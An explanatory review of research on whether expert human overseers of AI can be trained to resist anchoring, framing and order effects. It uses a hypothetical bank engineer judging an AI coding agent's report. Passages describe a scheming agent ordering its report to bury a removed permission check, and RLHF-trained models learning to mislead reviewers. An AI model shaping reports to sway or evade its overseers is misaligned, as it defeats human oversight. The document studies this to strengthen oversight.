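# Can expert overseers be trained to resist manipulation of their judgment by AI outputs?

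## What do human overseers judge, and how can an AI's output bias them?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what AI systems produce or do, and that somebody acts on their verdicts. Developers train models on those verdicts, companies use them to decide whether to use a piece of AI work, and operators use them to stop a system that misbehaves. Each use assumes that the verdict reflects the quality of the work, and often it does. But decades of psychological research have found that judgments also shift with the first number a person sees, the wording of a fact and the order of the evidence. An AI system that writes up its own work supplies all three, so its output can bias the people judging it.

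In an imaginary case, a security engineer at a bank has half an hour to approve or reject a change to the software that decides who may issue refunds. An AI coding agent, a program that carries out software tasks with little supervision, wrote the 900-line change and a one-page report on what it altered, which tests it ran and how risky the change is. The engineer is supposed to judge the code, but in half an hour much of what she judges is the report.

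She is an overseer, a person whose judgment of an AI's output others use to train, approve, correct or stop the system. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are typically either domain experts, who know enough to judge whether an output is accurate, or oversight experts, who are trained to spot AI failures. If the engineer watched hundreds of such changes a day for the rare dangerous one, she would be a monitor. If she invented refund requests to try to trick the new code, she would be a red-teamer, an overseer who chooses tests and questions to make an AI system fail. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, add auditing and "reward evaluation", which means scoring outputs for use in training.

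Given a week, the engineer could probably work out for herself whether the change is safe. Scalable oversight refers both to the problem of judging AI work that people could not reliably judge unaided and to the methods meant to address it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) were concerned with making a limited amount of human oversight sufficient for training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) were concerned with supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The *Cognitive Science* agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives an example close to the engineer's, in which a model writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. A second AI might assist such judges, or two AIs might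 argue for opposing answers in front of them, a method called debate. A person still decides in both cases, and that person's biases can lead to systematic errors, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias*.

### Anchoring, framing and order

Suppose the agent's report opens by estimating a 2% chance that the change breaks something. The engineer would have estimated 15% from reading the code alone, but after seeing the agent's figure she estimates 6%. This is anchoring, the pull of a previously seen number or answer on a later estimate. Some movement toward the agent's figure may be justified, because the figure is evidence if the agent's estimates have a good record. The engineer is biased if she moves further than that record warrants. A verdict can also be an anchor. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes, in a review of how agent oversight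 goes wrong, that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before they have formed their own.

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts in different words. The report could state that the new code handled 970 of 1,000 simulated refund requests correctly, or that it mishandled 30 of 1,000. The engineer shows a framing effect if they approve the code after reading the first version but would have rejected it after reading the second.

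An order effect is a change in judgment caused by presenting the same items in a different sequence. Four items in the report are reassuring test results, and one is a note that the agent removed a permission check, calling it a duplicate. An engineer who reads the test results first may assume the removal was routine cleanup. If she reads the note first, she may search the results for the test that should have caught the removal.

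An AI's report can bias an overseer without containing a false sentence. It therefore helps to define manipulation broadly, as influence, intended or not, that changes a judgment by exploiting a bias or withholding evidence rather than by giving better reasons.

### Accident, intent and training for approval

The 2% may appear at the top of the report because the bank's template puts it there. In that case the bias is accidental, since nobody chose the layout for its effect on the engineer. On another day the agent's number might be too high and make her too cautious.

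An AI's output can also be deliberately persuasive. A vendor may instruct its agent to present every change in the best light, or the agent itself may be scheming, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A scheming agent whose objective included removing the permission check would have a reason to put that note last.

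Training can also make an AI's output misleading in a way that is neither accidental nor intended. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If raters reliably approve of some kinds of wrong answer, training rewards those too. Irving and Askell (2019) pointed out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that such a system could mislead without any intent to deceive, because it might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people call best.

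Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, produced the effect in an experiment. In a pilot, they found that reviewers wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so they rewarded a small coding model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs from before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the programs written after training, though these were barely more correct, and the share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained model wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed the reviewers' tests. Its code was less readable and had fewer of the errors that people typically check for.

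Wrong verdicts also rose, from 40.8% to 48.2%, on a reading-comprehension task where the researchers used a general reward learned from the public's preferences between chatbots, so the effect isn't limited to rewards copied from the reviewers' own habits. The models were small and the reviewers were hurried, so little can be inferred from the size of the effect about how well a senior engineer would judge the output of a 2026 model. But the experiment does show that standard training can produce the effect without anyone intending it. It also gives a practical reason to distinguish intended from unintended deception. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had been nearly perfect at spotting deliberately planted deception, but it did no better than chance on these programs.

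Bowkis and colleagues argue that when training optimises work for human approval, the mistakes that remain are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that AI agents make mistakes unlike human ones. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. This matters for experts in particular because engineers learn where to look for errors largely by reading other people's code.

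It also complicates any plan to train the overseers. If the engineer learns to write five tests instead of two, and her verdicts feed into the next round of training, then the next model trains against five tests. Teaching her to write more tests may still help, because with enough good tests the easiest way to pass may be to write a correct program. Uncorrected biases also feed into later training. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes how errors become embedded in later models when people accept flawed AI suggestions while preparing training data.

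### Changing the reviewer or changing the review

The bank could give the engineer debiasing training, which is teaching or practice meant to change how a person judges. A course could explain anchoring, let her practise on old cases and teach her to consider the opposite, which means listing reasons why a first answer could be wrong. Alternatively, the bank could add a procedural safeguard, a change in how a review is arranged that reduces bias without relying on the reviewer's skill in resisting it. For example, the review software could hide the agent's 2% until she has entered her own estimate. Shi and colleagues used similar safeguards in one of their tests, in which an AI offered raters up to three candidate answers. They showed the candidates in random order and withheld the AI's confidence.

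The distinction follows Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), whose *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* reviews experiments on reducing bias. They reserve "debiasing" for training, warnings and feedback, which work "in the decision-maker's mind" and demand effort from that person. In their other category, choice architecture, someone redesigns the decision or the way information appears, and the decision-maker has nothing extra to do. A few "dual" interventions combine the two.

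Choice architecture and procedural safeguards overlap, but they are not the same thing, and the difference matters for oversight. As the review defines it, choice architecture needs an architect who has already identified the less biased option and can steer people toward it, for instance by making it the default. Nobody at the bank knows whether the refund code is safe. That is why there is a review. Making "reject" the default would change how many changes get through without making anyone better at telling which ones should. The safeguards that carry over to oversight are those that work without knowledge of the answer, such as hiding a number for a while or shuffling a list. (Asking the engineer to commit to an estimate first does cost her some effort, so it would not count as pure choice architecture either.)

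Fasolo and colleagues collected 100 experiments from 62 articles published between 1986 and 2022. Of these, 32 tested debiasing, 62 tested choice architecture and 6 tested a combination. Both approaches reduced biases in every category the reviewers distinguished, but the review drew only on journals of above-average influence, so it may well underrepresent failures. None of the experiments compared the two approaches directly. Comparing results across studies is no substitute, because the experiments differed greatly in setting and size. Of the debiasing experiments, 23 of 32 took place in a laboratory, against 24 of 62 for choice architecture, and the average sample was 232 people for debiasing and 2,254 for choice architecture. The reviewers suggest, as a proposition for future research to test, that debiasing suits complex, uncertain decisions in which nobody has yet identified the best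 option. The engineer's position fits that description well.

Researchers usually report how much an intervention helped as a standardized effect size, most often Cohen's d. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of individual scores. A d of 0.5 in favour of training means that the average trained person scored higher than about 69% of untrained people, whatever scale the study used.

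### Stricter or more discerning?

An effect size shows how much a reviewer's scores changed, but not whether the reviewer got better at telling good outputs from bad or only became stricter. Signal detection theory separates the two, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

The theory pictures each output as giving the reviewer some impression of badness. Bad outputs give stronger impressions on average, but the two sets overlap. The reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in other words how well she tells good output from bad. The criterion is where she places the threshold, and so how readily she rejects output of either kind. Two observable rates are enough to estimate both: the hit rate, here the share of bad outputs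 she rejects, and the false alarm rate, the share of good outputs she rejects. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle (z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1). The usual measure of the criterion, c, is minus the average of the same two z values. A lower c means a greater readiness to reject.

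Say the engineer rejects 60% of bad changes and 20% of good ones. Her d' is then 0.25 − (−0.84), or 1.09. After a course on AI errors, she rejects 75% of the bad changes but also 34% of the good ones, so her d' is still about 1.09. She has become stricter but is no better at telling bad changes from good ones, although the course would look successful from the 75% alone. The table compares her with a reviewer who did improve, on 2,000 changes of which 20 are bad.

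| Reviewer | Bad rejected | Good rejected | d' | c | Bad changes caught (of 20) | Good changes rejected (of 1,980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 | 12 | 396 |
| After, stricter only | 75% | 34% | 1.09 | −0.13 | 15 | 673 |
| After, more discerning | 75% | 20% | 1.52 | 0.08 | 15 | 396 |

By being stricter, she caught three more failures but sent back 277 more good changes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed failure would do. It might be worthwhile at a bank, and almost certainly would be for a system that could do irreversible harm. But the bank could have got the same result without a course, by telling her to reject more changes.

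The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that measures against this bias may lead overseers to discount AI outputs too heavily, but adds that such overcorrection may fit the Act's purpose better than undercorrection.

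Shifts toward leniency are at least as easy to find. Shi and colleagues asked paid online raters to judge, among other things, whether detailed plans for AI agents were safe. Without assistance, majority verdicts were right on 89.7% of the unsafe plans. With two forms of AI assistance, that figure fell to 81.2% and 84.9%, while accuracy on the safe plans rose. A shift toward approval would produce this pattern, and a study that reported only overall accuracy could have missed it. The raters were not experts. The researchers also could not establish that they had assigned raters to the conditions at random, so the assistance may not be the whole cause.

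Sensitivity also has a limit that training cannot raise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, describes the overseer's ability to detect the relevant cues as a precondition. It lists poor interfaces, short viewing times and lack of training among the obstacles. If the report leaves out the missing permission check and the engineer never reaches line 640, her skill at weighing evidence cannot help her catch the problem.

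### How the question arose

In 2019, when most AI safety research concerned algorithms, Irving and Askell argued that if developers plan to align AI by learning from human judgments, safety depends partly on the quality of the judges, which only experiments on people can measure. AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the AI's part. They worried that a well-trained debater facing a weak judge would learn to win with convincing but wrong arguments. They asked "Can we train people to be better judges?" and suggested trying practice, debiasing, peer review and training in argument mapping. They also asked whether the ability would carry over from one subject to another. They hoped for "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur "superforecasters" who out-predict many professionals.

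AI systems no longer need human stand-ins, and government researchers now study the question too. AISI lists "systematic human error" as a research problem. In its setup, a model produces outputs whose quality is knowable in principle. Human raters judge them, perhaps with help from weaker AIs, and developers use the judgments to align the model. The model is assumed to know more about the task than the raters do, so even an expert may know less than the system being judged. The engineer, for example, may know more about refund software than anyone else at the bank but less than the agent. The agenda focuses mainly on how to design the rating process, including how to weight raters by confidence, pool their answers or let them confer. It also covers human auditors who must confirm alarms about possibly scheming systems, often in unfamiliar code, and who may have to review material that is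 nearly all fine.

In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues named five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, contested values, limited attention, limited counterfactual reasoning, and checks that exceed the supervisor's expertise. Debiasing training targets biased judgment and may help with attention, but it cannot supply missing expertise. Bowkis and colleagues expect that selecting and training judges will probably not be enough, though most of their argument concerns research that no human can fully check. They did not measure this, and measurements are scarce in general. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues hold that anchoring and similar distortions contaminate the feedback that trains commercial AI systems, and that researchers have rarely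 applied psychological findings about these distortions to the judging of open-ended text.

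## What reduces anchoring in experts, and what fails?

The engineer in the imaginary case would have put the risk at 15%, but after reading the agent's 2% she estimated 6%. In real life nobody sees both of her numbers, because once she has seen an anchor she can't give the estimate she would have given without it. Researchers get around this by showing different anchors to different groups and comparing the answers. They often report the result as an anchoring index, a measure that goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995):

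anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose the bank asks its engineers how many of the next 100 changes will need a correction. Half of them first see the figure 20, and their median answer is 38. The other half first see 80, and their median answer is 62. The index is (62 − 38) / (80 − 20), or 0.4. It would be 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the median answers were as far apart as the anchors.

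Cohen's d can give a different impression of the same data. Klein and colleagues repeated the 1995 experiment in 2014, and FORRT's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the attempt as a success. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the standardized effect was much larger than in the original, although the estimates moved less in every case. The post attributes this to how the effect size is defined. When a group's answers lie close together, a small movement can produce a large d. The relevant measure for the refund code is how far the estimate moves.

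### When anchors have the most influence

Schley and Weingarten pooled 2,601 effect sizes in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*. The average was a Hedges' g of 0.825 (Cohen's d corrected for small samples), and it stayed large after they adjusted for journals' preference for positive results. At that size, the average person who saw a high anchor would give a higher estimate than about 80% of the people who saw a low one.

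The results varied widely between studies, however. About 94% of that variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular review. Effects were smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, when people saw it only in passing, or when it measured something other than the quantity they had to estimate. None of these conditions applies to the agent's 2%, which is an estimate of exactly what the engineer has to judge, from a source that presumably has relevant information.

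The studies compared in a meta-analysis may differ in more than the feature of interest. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment on 1,968 people that deliberately varied many features. Anchoring grew when people had something else to keep in mind (cognitive load) and when the anchors were more extreme. It shrank with debiasing and when the anchors carried less information about the answer. People who thought they knew more about the subject anchored less. Paying people for accuracy made little or no difference, and neither did a page break between the anchor and the question. So the bank probably wouldn't help the engineer much by moving the 2% to the previous screen.

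The meta-analysis and the experiment conflict on whether incentives reduce anchoring. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier paper that combined the two, reports smaller effects in past studies that offered incentives, but no reduction from incentives in the experiment.

The experiment is the better evidence because it deliberately varied the payments. *Anchoring in economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) pooled 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for goods and also found no discernible effect of financial incentives.

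### Why anchors work, and what should help

Two explanations have guided most attempts to weaken anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman proposed one of them, insufficient adjustment, in 1974, after an experiment with a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65. People said whether the percentage of UN members that were African was above or below that number, then gave their own estimate, which tended toward the number on the wheel. On this account, a person starts at the anchor and moves away until she reaches a value that seems acceptable. The engineer finds 2% too low and stops at 6%, the first figure she finds acceptable. More effort should move her further from the anchor, so payment and warnings should weaken anchoring, while distraction and hurry should strengthen it.

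In Mussweiler and Strack's selective accessibility model, anchoring starts before the engineer makes her own estimate. She first considers whether the risk could really be 2%, which brings to mind reasons it might be, such as the tests passing and the agent's last ten changes being fine. Those reasons are still uppermost in her mind when she makes her estimate. Trying harder won't help much if she thinks only about them. She also needs reasons the risk might not be 2%, which she has to produce when she uses consider-the-opposite.

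Epley and Gilovich argued that each explanation is right for a different kind of anchor. Someone estimating the temperature at which vodka freezes may start from the freezing point of water, knowing it is wrong, and adjust. When someone else supplies the anchor, people look for reasons to support it instead. The agent supplied the 2%, so on this view neither money nor warnings should do much to reduce the engineer's anchoring.

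Neither model has done well in later tests. The metastudy's results fit the adjustment model better than selective accessibility, but they also fit a "noise" account, in which an anchor has more influence when a person has a vaguer sense of the answer. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested a central prediction of the adjustment model, that people with less time will stay closer to the anchor. They found no such effect in four studies with 898 participants. They would discard the current version of the model, though they still expect some adjustment model to succeed.

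The anchoring effect disappeared in two of those four studies, the two that replaced typed numbers with a visual scale or a choice between two options. A third explanation, scale distortion, might account for this. It holds that an anchor changes how people use a scale of numbers without changing their beliefs. If so, the engineer's opinion of the code could be intact even though her 6% is wrong, and the bank might do better to change the form of the question than to train her. Those two studies were designed to test something else, so they are weak evidence for redesigning a review, but the idea is easy to try. While the theories remain unsettled, a remedy's results in direct tests are better evidence than the theory behind it.

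### Does expertise protect?

Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents and students tour a house and appraise it after giving them different listing prices. Both groups' valuations followed the listing price. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman gives an anchoring index of 41% for the agents and 48% for the students, and says the students admitted the influence while the agents denied it. A later experiment with agents and students, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, produced an index of 67% for the agents. Black (1997), in *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited*, found that people who knew the property market often neglected pricing information that was hard to process and relied on the seller's asking price.

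Diaz (1997), in *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, found weaker evidence of anchoring when he gave some appraisers an earlier valuation by an anonymous expert. Their valuations differed from the other appraisers' in the direction anchoring predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. He had expected strong support for anchoring and concluded that it may be subtler than people generally believe.

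Sentencing experiments with openly random numbers answer another possible defense of the estate agents, that a listing price is evidence. Sellers know something about their houses, and the agents had no reason to suspect that a researcher had picked the number.

For one study in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack recruited practising judges and prosecutors, with an average of 13 years' experience, at an educational conference. The participants read a realistic case file about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation and were told that the number was random. They said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and passed sentence (Englich, 2006, *Blind or Biased?*). The average sentence was about four months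 after the low demand and six after the high one, according to The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*. Using these averages in place of medians gives an anchoring index of about 0.33.

In the next study, participants rolled dice for the number, to remove any doubt that it was random. The dice were loaded to give three or nine. Afterwards 79% of participants said the result was irrelevant to their sentence, yet those who had rolled a nine gave longer sentences. They averaged eight months, against five for those who had rolled a three, an anchoring index of 0.5, according to a passage from Kahneman's book reproduced by Quotewise. Kahneman describes the participants as judges with more than fifteen years on the bench, but Englich, who ran the study, describes them as junior lawyers with their first experience in criminal courts. Kahneman's version therefore overstates what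 the study shows about expertise, although the experienced judges in the other study were also influenced by a random number.

These experiments were small, with 39 people in the random-demand study and 52 in the dice study, but their results were notably consistent. Englich and her colleagues found similar effects when a journalist asked judges whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year, or three, and when a spectator shouted "Give him five years in jail!" She reports that across this work, experienced judges differed from junior lawyers only in feeling much more certain of their judgments, which were just as biased. This weakens the case for giving more weight to confident raters, an option on the AISI research agenda.

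Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, pooled 29 legal studies with 8,549 participants, including 2,177 legal professionals. They analyzed studies with a no-anchor control group separately, because participants who see no anchor may supply their own. The table gives their results as Cohen's d.

| Comparison | All participants | After correction for publication bias | Laypeople | Professionals |
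|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor against no anchor | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| High anchor against low anchor | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Professionals anchored less in both designs, by 23% and 11%, but neither difference was statistically significant. The professional group included 244 law students, and the comparison is mostly between different studies that used different cases, so it could easily miss a modest benefit of experience or show one that doesn't exist. Bystranowski and colleagues note that an earlier meta-analysis of negotiation experiments also found a smaller effect for professionals, but that difference was not significant either. They call for replications of the individual legal studies because of the signs of publication bias. In *Biases in legal decision-making*, Teichman, Zamir and Ritov (2023) summarize research on judges and juries as showing that legal training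 and experience sometimes reduce cognitive biases but often do not.

This seems to conflict with the metastudy, in which people who thought they knew more anchored less. The difference may partly be that knowing a field is not the same as knowing the quantity in question. A judge can know the criminal law thoroughly and still have no way to learn that four months was right and six was wrong. On the noise account, that kind of knowledge should give little protection against anchoring, and having seen many similar cases and learned how each turned out should give more. The metastudy's finding is also a correlation, so something else about the confident participants may explain it. If the distinction holds, the engineer's years at the bank will help her less than a list of the last 200 refund changes and how many of them broke something.

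### Warnings, payments and counterarguments

The easiest remedy to try is warning people about anchoring. Englich cites experiments by Wilson and colleagues (1996) in which neither forewarning nor motivation to be accurate reduced the effect. Epley and Gilovich (2005), however, reported that warnings and payments both moved people further from starting points they had thought of themselves, but not from anchors the experimenter provided.

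It now looks doubtful that forewarning reduces anchoring even when people generate the anchors themselves. In three replications with 657 participants, Röseler and colleagues (2024) found robust anchoring and no sign that forewarning reduced it for either kind of anchor. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists another failed replication, by Kroworsch and colleagues (2021), who found evidence against a benefit for self-generated anchors. Röseler's replications could have missed a small benefit, since they also found no effect of cognitive load, while the metastudy, with three times as many people, did find one. Still, these experiments suggest that practically all of the anchoring remains after a warning.

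The weakness of a warning is that the engineer learns only that the 2% may have influenced her, not by how much, and she can't observe the influence herself. The dice roll influenced the lawyers even though they already knew the number meant nothing.

Paying people for accuracy also does little to reduce anchoring. The metastudy and the economics meta-analysis both point to an effect of incentives near zero. Anchoring was weaker in past studies that used incentives, but that may have other causes. A bank that pays its reviewers a bonus for accuracy may get more careful reading, but it should expect most of the anchoring to remain.

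Another idea is to offset one anchor with another, as a defendant does by answering a plaintiff's demand with a lower figure. Bystranowski and colleagues found conflicting results. In studies with an unanchored control group, the main anchor had an effect of 0.63 alone and 0.40 alongside a counteroffer. In studies that compared high and low anchors, the effect was larger with a counteroffer (1.18 against 0.84), but not significantly. Few studies had tested this. A second AI's risk estimate next to the first might be useful information, but there is little reason to rely on it to cancel the first one's anchoring effect.

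Consider-the-opposite has the best record with experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked German car experts to value a used car after mentioning a high or low price. The gap between the high and low groups was smaller among experts who first had to give reasons against the price mentioned. Nagtegaal and colleagues (2020) found that a brief written version also reduced anchoring in a survey experiment on 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom, though an exploratory analysis suggested that the benefit depended on the context. The metastudy also reports that debiasing reduced anchoring in a large preregistered experiment, and Morewedge and colleagues have reduced it with longer training. Because these are all reductions, we should expect some of the anchor's influence to remain.

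The technique came out of the selective accessibility model, which has since lost support, so it may work for some other reason. Listing objections might give people a firmer sense of the answer, as the noise account would suggest, or it might draw their attention to facts they had skipped. The reason affects how to teach the technique. If the benefit comes from noticing skipped facts, an engineer who writes "the agent could be overconfident" will gain less than one who rereads the code and writes "no test covers refunds above the daily limit".

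Anchoring less also doesn't necessarily mean judging better. These experiments measured how far apart the high-anchor and low-anchor groups' estimates were, and a prison sentence or a used car has no exact correct value against which to check them. If an AI correctly estimates a risk at 2%, an engineer who lists four reasons to distrust that figure may talk herself out of the right answer. Over many reviews, she could become stricter without getting better at telling good estimates from bad ones, and she would still score well on an anchoring index. A test for overseers would need cases with known outcomes, some where the AI's number was right and some where it was wrong.

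Workload is the other difficulty. The engineer, who has half an hour, can spare two minutes to list objections, but a monitor who sees hundreds of changes a day cannot do that for each one. A monitor's attention is also divided, and anchors were stronger in the metastudy when attention was divided. The bank could reserve the exercise for changes with serious consequences, or hide the agent's figure until the reviewer has written her own.

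### Why it is hard to select people who resist anchors

If training removes only part of the effect, the bank might prefer to hire engineers who were never very susceptible, but it would need a test to identify them. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) checked whether such tests exist, using data from 41 studies in which 9,825 people each answered at least two anchoring questions.

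Researchers used four methods to score how far each person stayed from the anchor on each question, then checked whether the scores were consistent across questions. The average correlation between questions was only 0.126, where 1 would be perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.3. Someone who resists an anchor about the length of a river is only slightly more likely than anyone else to resist one about the speed of a cat.

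A longer test can make up for weak questions, up to a point. If a test has k questions and their average correlation is r, its reliability is

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The median test length in these studies is six questions, which gives a reliability of 0.46 with r at 0.126. A test would need 17 questions to reach 0.7, a common minimum for research, and 63 to reach 0.9, a more suitable standard for deciding who gets a job.

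Even 63 questions might measure the wrong thing. In the few studies where scores agreed well, they mostly reflected whether a person tended to give high or low numbers in general. If every anchor on a test is too high, people who habitually guess high will look more susceptible than people who guess low. The bank would then hire low guessers, who aren't necessarily good judges of the risk of a software change.

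Advice-taking experiments, in which people give an estimate, see somebody else's and then revise their own, provide a related measure that is reliable. People who revise a lot on one question tend to revise a lot on others. Röseler and colleagues left these studies out because a person's first estimate acts as a second anchor, so the score reflects a preference for outside advice over one's own opinion. That preference is relevant to reviewing AI work, but a low score is not good in itself, because an engineer who ignores the agent when it is right is also making mistakes.

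None of the 41 studies contained estimates from experts, so a test built on specialist questions might do better than these did. But it might also measure knowledge of the subject, which the bank could test directly. The correlations may be low because anchors affect everyone about equally, because susceptibility changes from hour to hour, or because there is no such trait.

The bank can test whether a training course reduces anchoring by assigning half its engineers to the course at random, giving everyone anchoring questions afterwards and comparing the two groups. Averages over many people can be precise even when individual scores are not, so this comparison can work even though a short version of the same test can't certify that a particular engineer now resists anchors.

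## What reduces framing and order effects in experts, and what fails?

Researchers test for a framing effect much as they test for anchoring. They might tell one group that the refund code handled 970 of 1,000 requests correctly and another that it mishandled 30, then compare the groups' verdicts. Framing looks easier to resist in one respect, because the engineer can turn either figure into the other by subtracting it from 1,000, whereas she can't recover the estimate she would have made without seeing the agent's 2%. Expertise should therefore protect against framing if it protects against any of these biases.

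### Framing effects in experts

McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked physicians, patients and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered the better chance of living five years, but 10 in 100 patients died during the operation or soon after. Some participants read how many patients survived, and others read how many died. Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that 84% of the physicians chose surgery after reading the survival figures, and 50% after reading the mortality figures. The physicians were about as susceptible to this framing as the patients, although they could presumably work out one set of figures from the other.

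Most later studies use a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people. One program will save 200 of them for sure, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second version describes the same programs by how many people die. With one program 400 people die for sure, and with the other there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. In the original experiment, 72% of people chose the sure option when they read about lives saved, and 22% chose it when they read about deaths.

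*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral judgments of this kind, with 49,564 participants. In experiments that showed each person only one frame, the average effect was d = 0.50. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the journals, and adding statistical estimates of 93 missing results lowered the average to 0.22. At that size, the average person shown one frame leans further toward the option it favours than 59% of people shown the other. Students and non-students did not differ significantly, but "non-student" covers nearly everybody, so the comparison is weak evidence about expertise.

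Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, gave intelligence agents, college students and older adults 30 risky choices framed as gains and losses. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident. College-educated adults fell about midway between the two, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. But the study included only 36 agents, all from one federal agency (Medical Xpress, 2013), so it is weak evidence that experience makes framing effects worse.

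A larger study of another profession found neither this reversal nor any protection against framing. In *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 certified public accountants, with an average of 11 years in practice, and 648 students. Each person answered one problem about a disease and one about a business, with one framed as a gain and the other as a loss. Among students, 30% took the gamble in the gain frame and 65% in the loss frame, compared with 42% and 78% of accountants. The accountants were more willing to gamble overall, but the framing shifted both groups' choices by about 35 percentage points.

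The accountants had no special advantage on the business problems. Their framing effects were slightly smaller there than on the disease problems, but the students' effects shrank by the same amount. Scoring well on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, did not help either. Accountants showed a framing effect at every score, and students with higher scores showed larger effects.

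Reyna and colleagues explain this with fuzzy-trace theory, in which people store the exact numbers but decide mainly on the gist. The gist of the "saved" version is a choice between saving some people and perhaps saving nobody, which favours the sure option. In the "die" version, it is a choice between some people dying and perhaps nobody dying, which favours the gamble. Experienced people rely on gist at least as much as novices do, so they don't use their skill with numbers. The theory has some support from experiments in which researchers left out the part of the gamble where nobody is saved. The framing effect often disappeared, even though the omission doesn't change the expected values.

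On this account, the engineer reads "970 handled correctly" and remembers "it works", or reads "30 mishandled" and remembers "it breaks". But she is judging a single score, whereas people given the disease problem choose between a certainty and a gamble. Peters and colleagues (2006), in *Numeracy and Decision Making*, used a closer parallel, in which people rated students' work from exam scores given as percent correct or percent incorrect. The wording had less influence on people who were good with numbers. So the wording of a plain failure rate may influence an engineer less than the wording of the disease problem influenced the accountants, though nobody in the exam-score experiment was judging work in their own profession.

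### Philosophers and the cases they teach

Moral philosophers assess written cases for a living, and part of the skill is ignoring irrelevant differences between them. They also know the standard test cases well, including the trolley problem. In the Switch version, somebody diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In the Push version, somebody stops the boxcar by pushing a person in front of it. Most people think Switch is more acceptable.

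Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order of such cases for philosophers, other academics and non-academics. Among philosophers, 54% rated the two actions as morally equal when they read Switch first, compared with 73% when they read Push first. The corresponding figures were 55% and 71% for other academics, 53% and 68% for non-academics, and 50% and 75% for philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics. Order effects were similar in size in all groups across three kinds of case, including whether a drunk driver who kills somebody is worse than one who hits a tree.

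Order affects judgments of Switch more than judgments of Push because they are less settled. People who have just condemned Push tend to judge Switch more harshly to be consistent, while people who have approved Switch still condemn Push. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) describes the same pattern in earlier research, where order changes judgments only of actions that people normally accept, and only when an unacceptable action comes immediately before. A monitor who has just rejected a dangerous output might likewise apply too strict a criterion to the harmless one that follows, for a reason unrelated to that second output.

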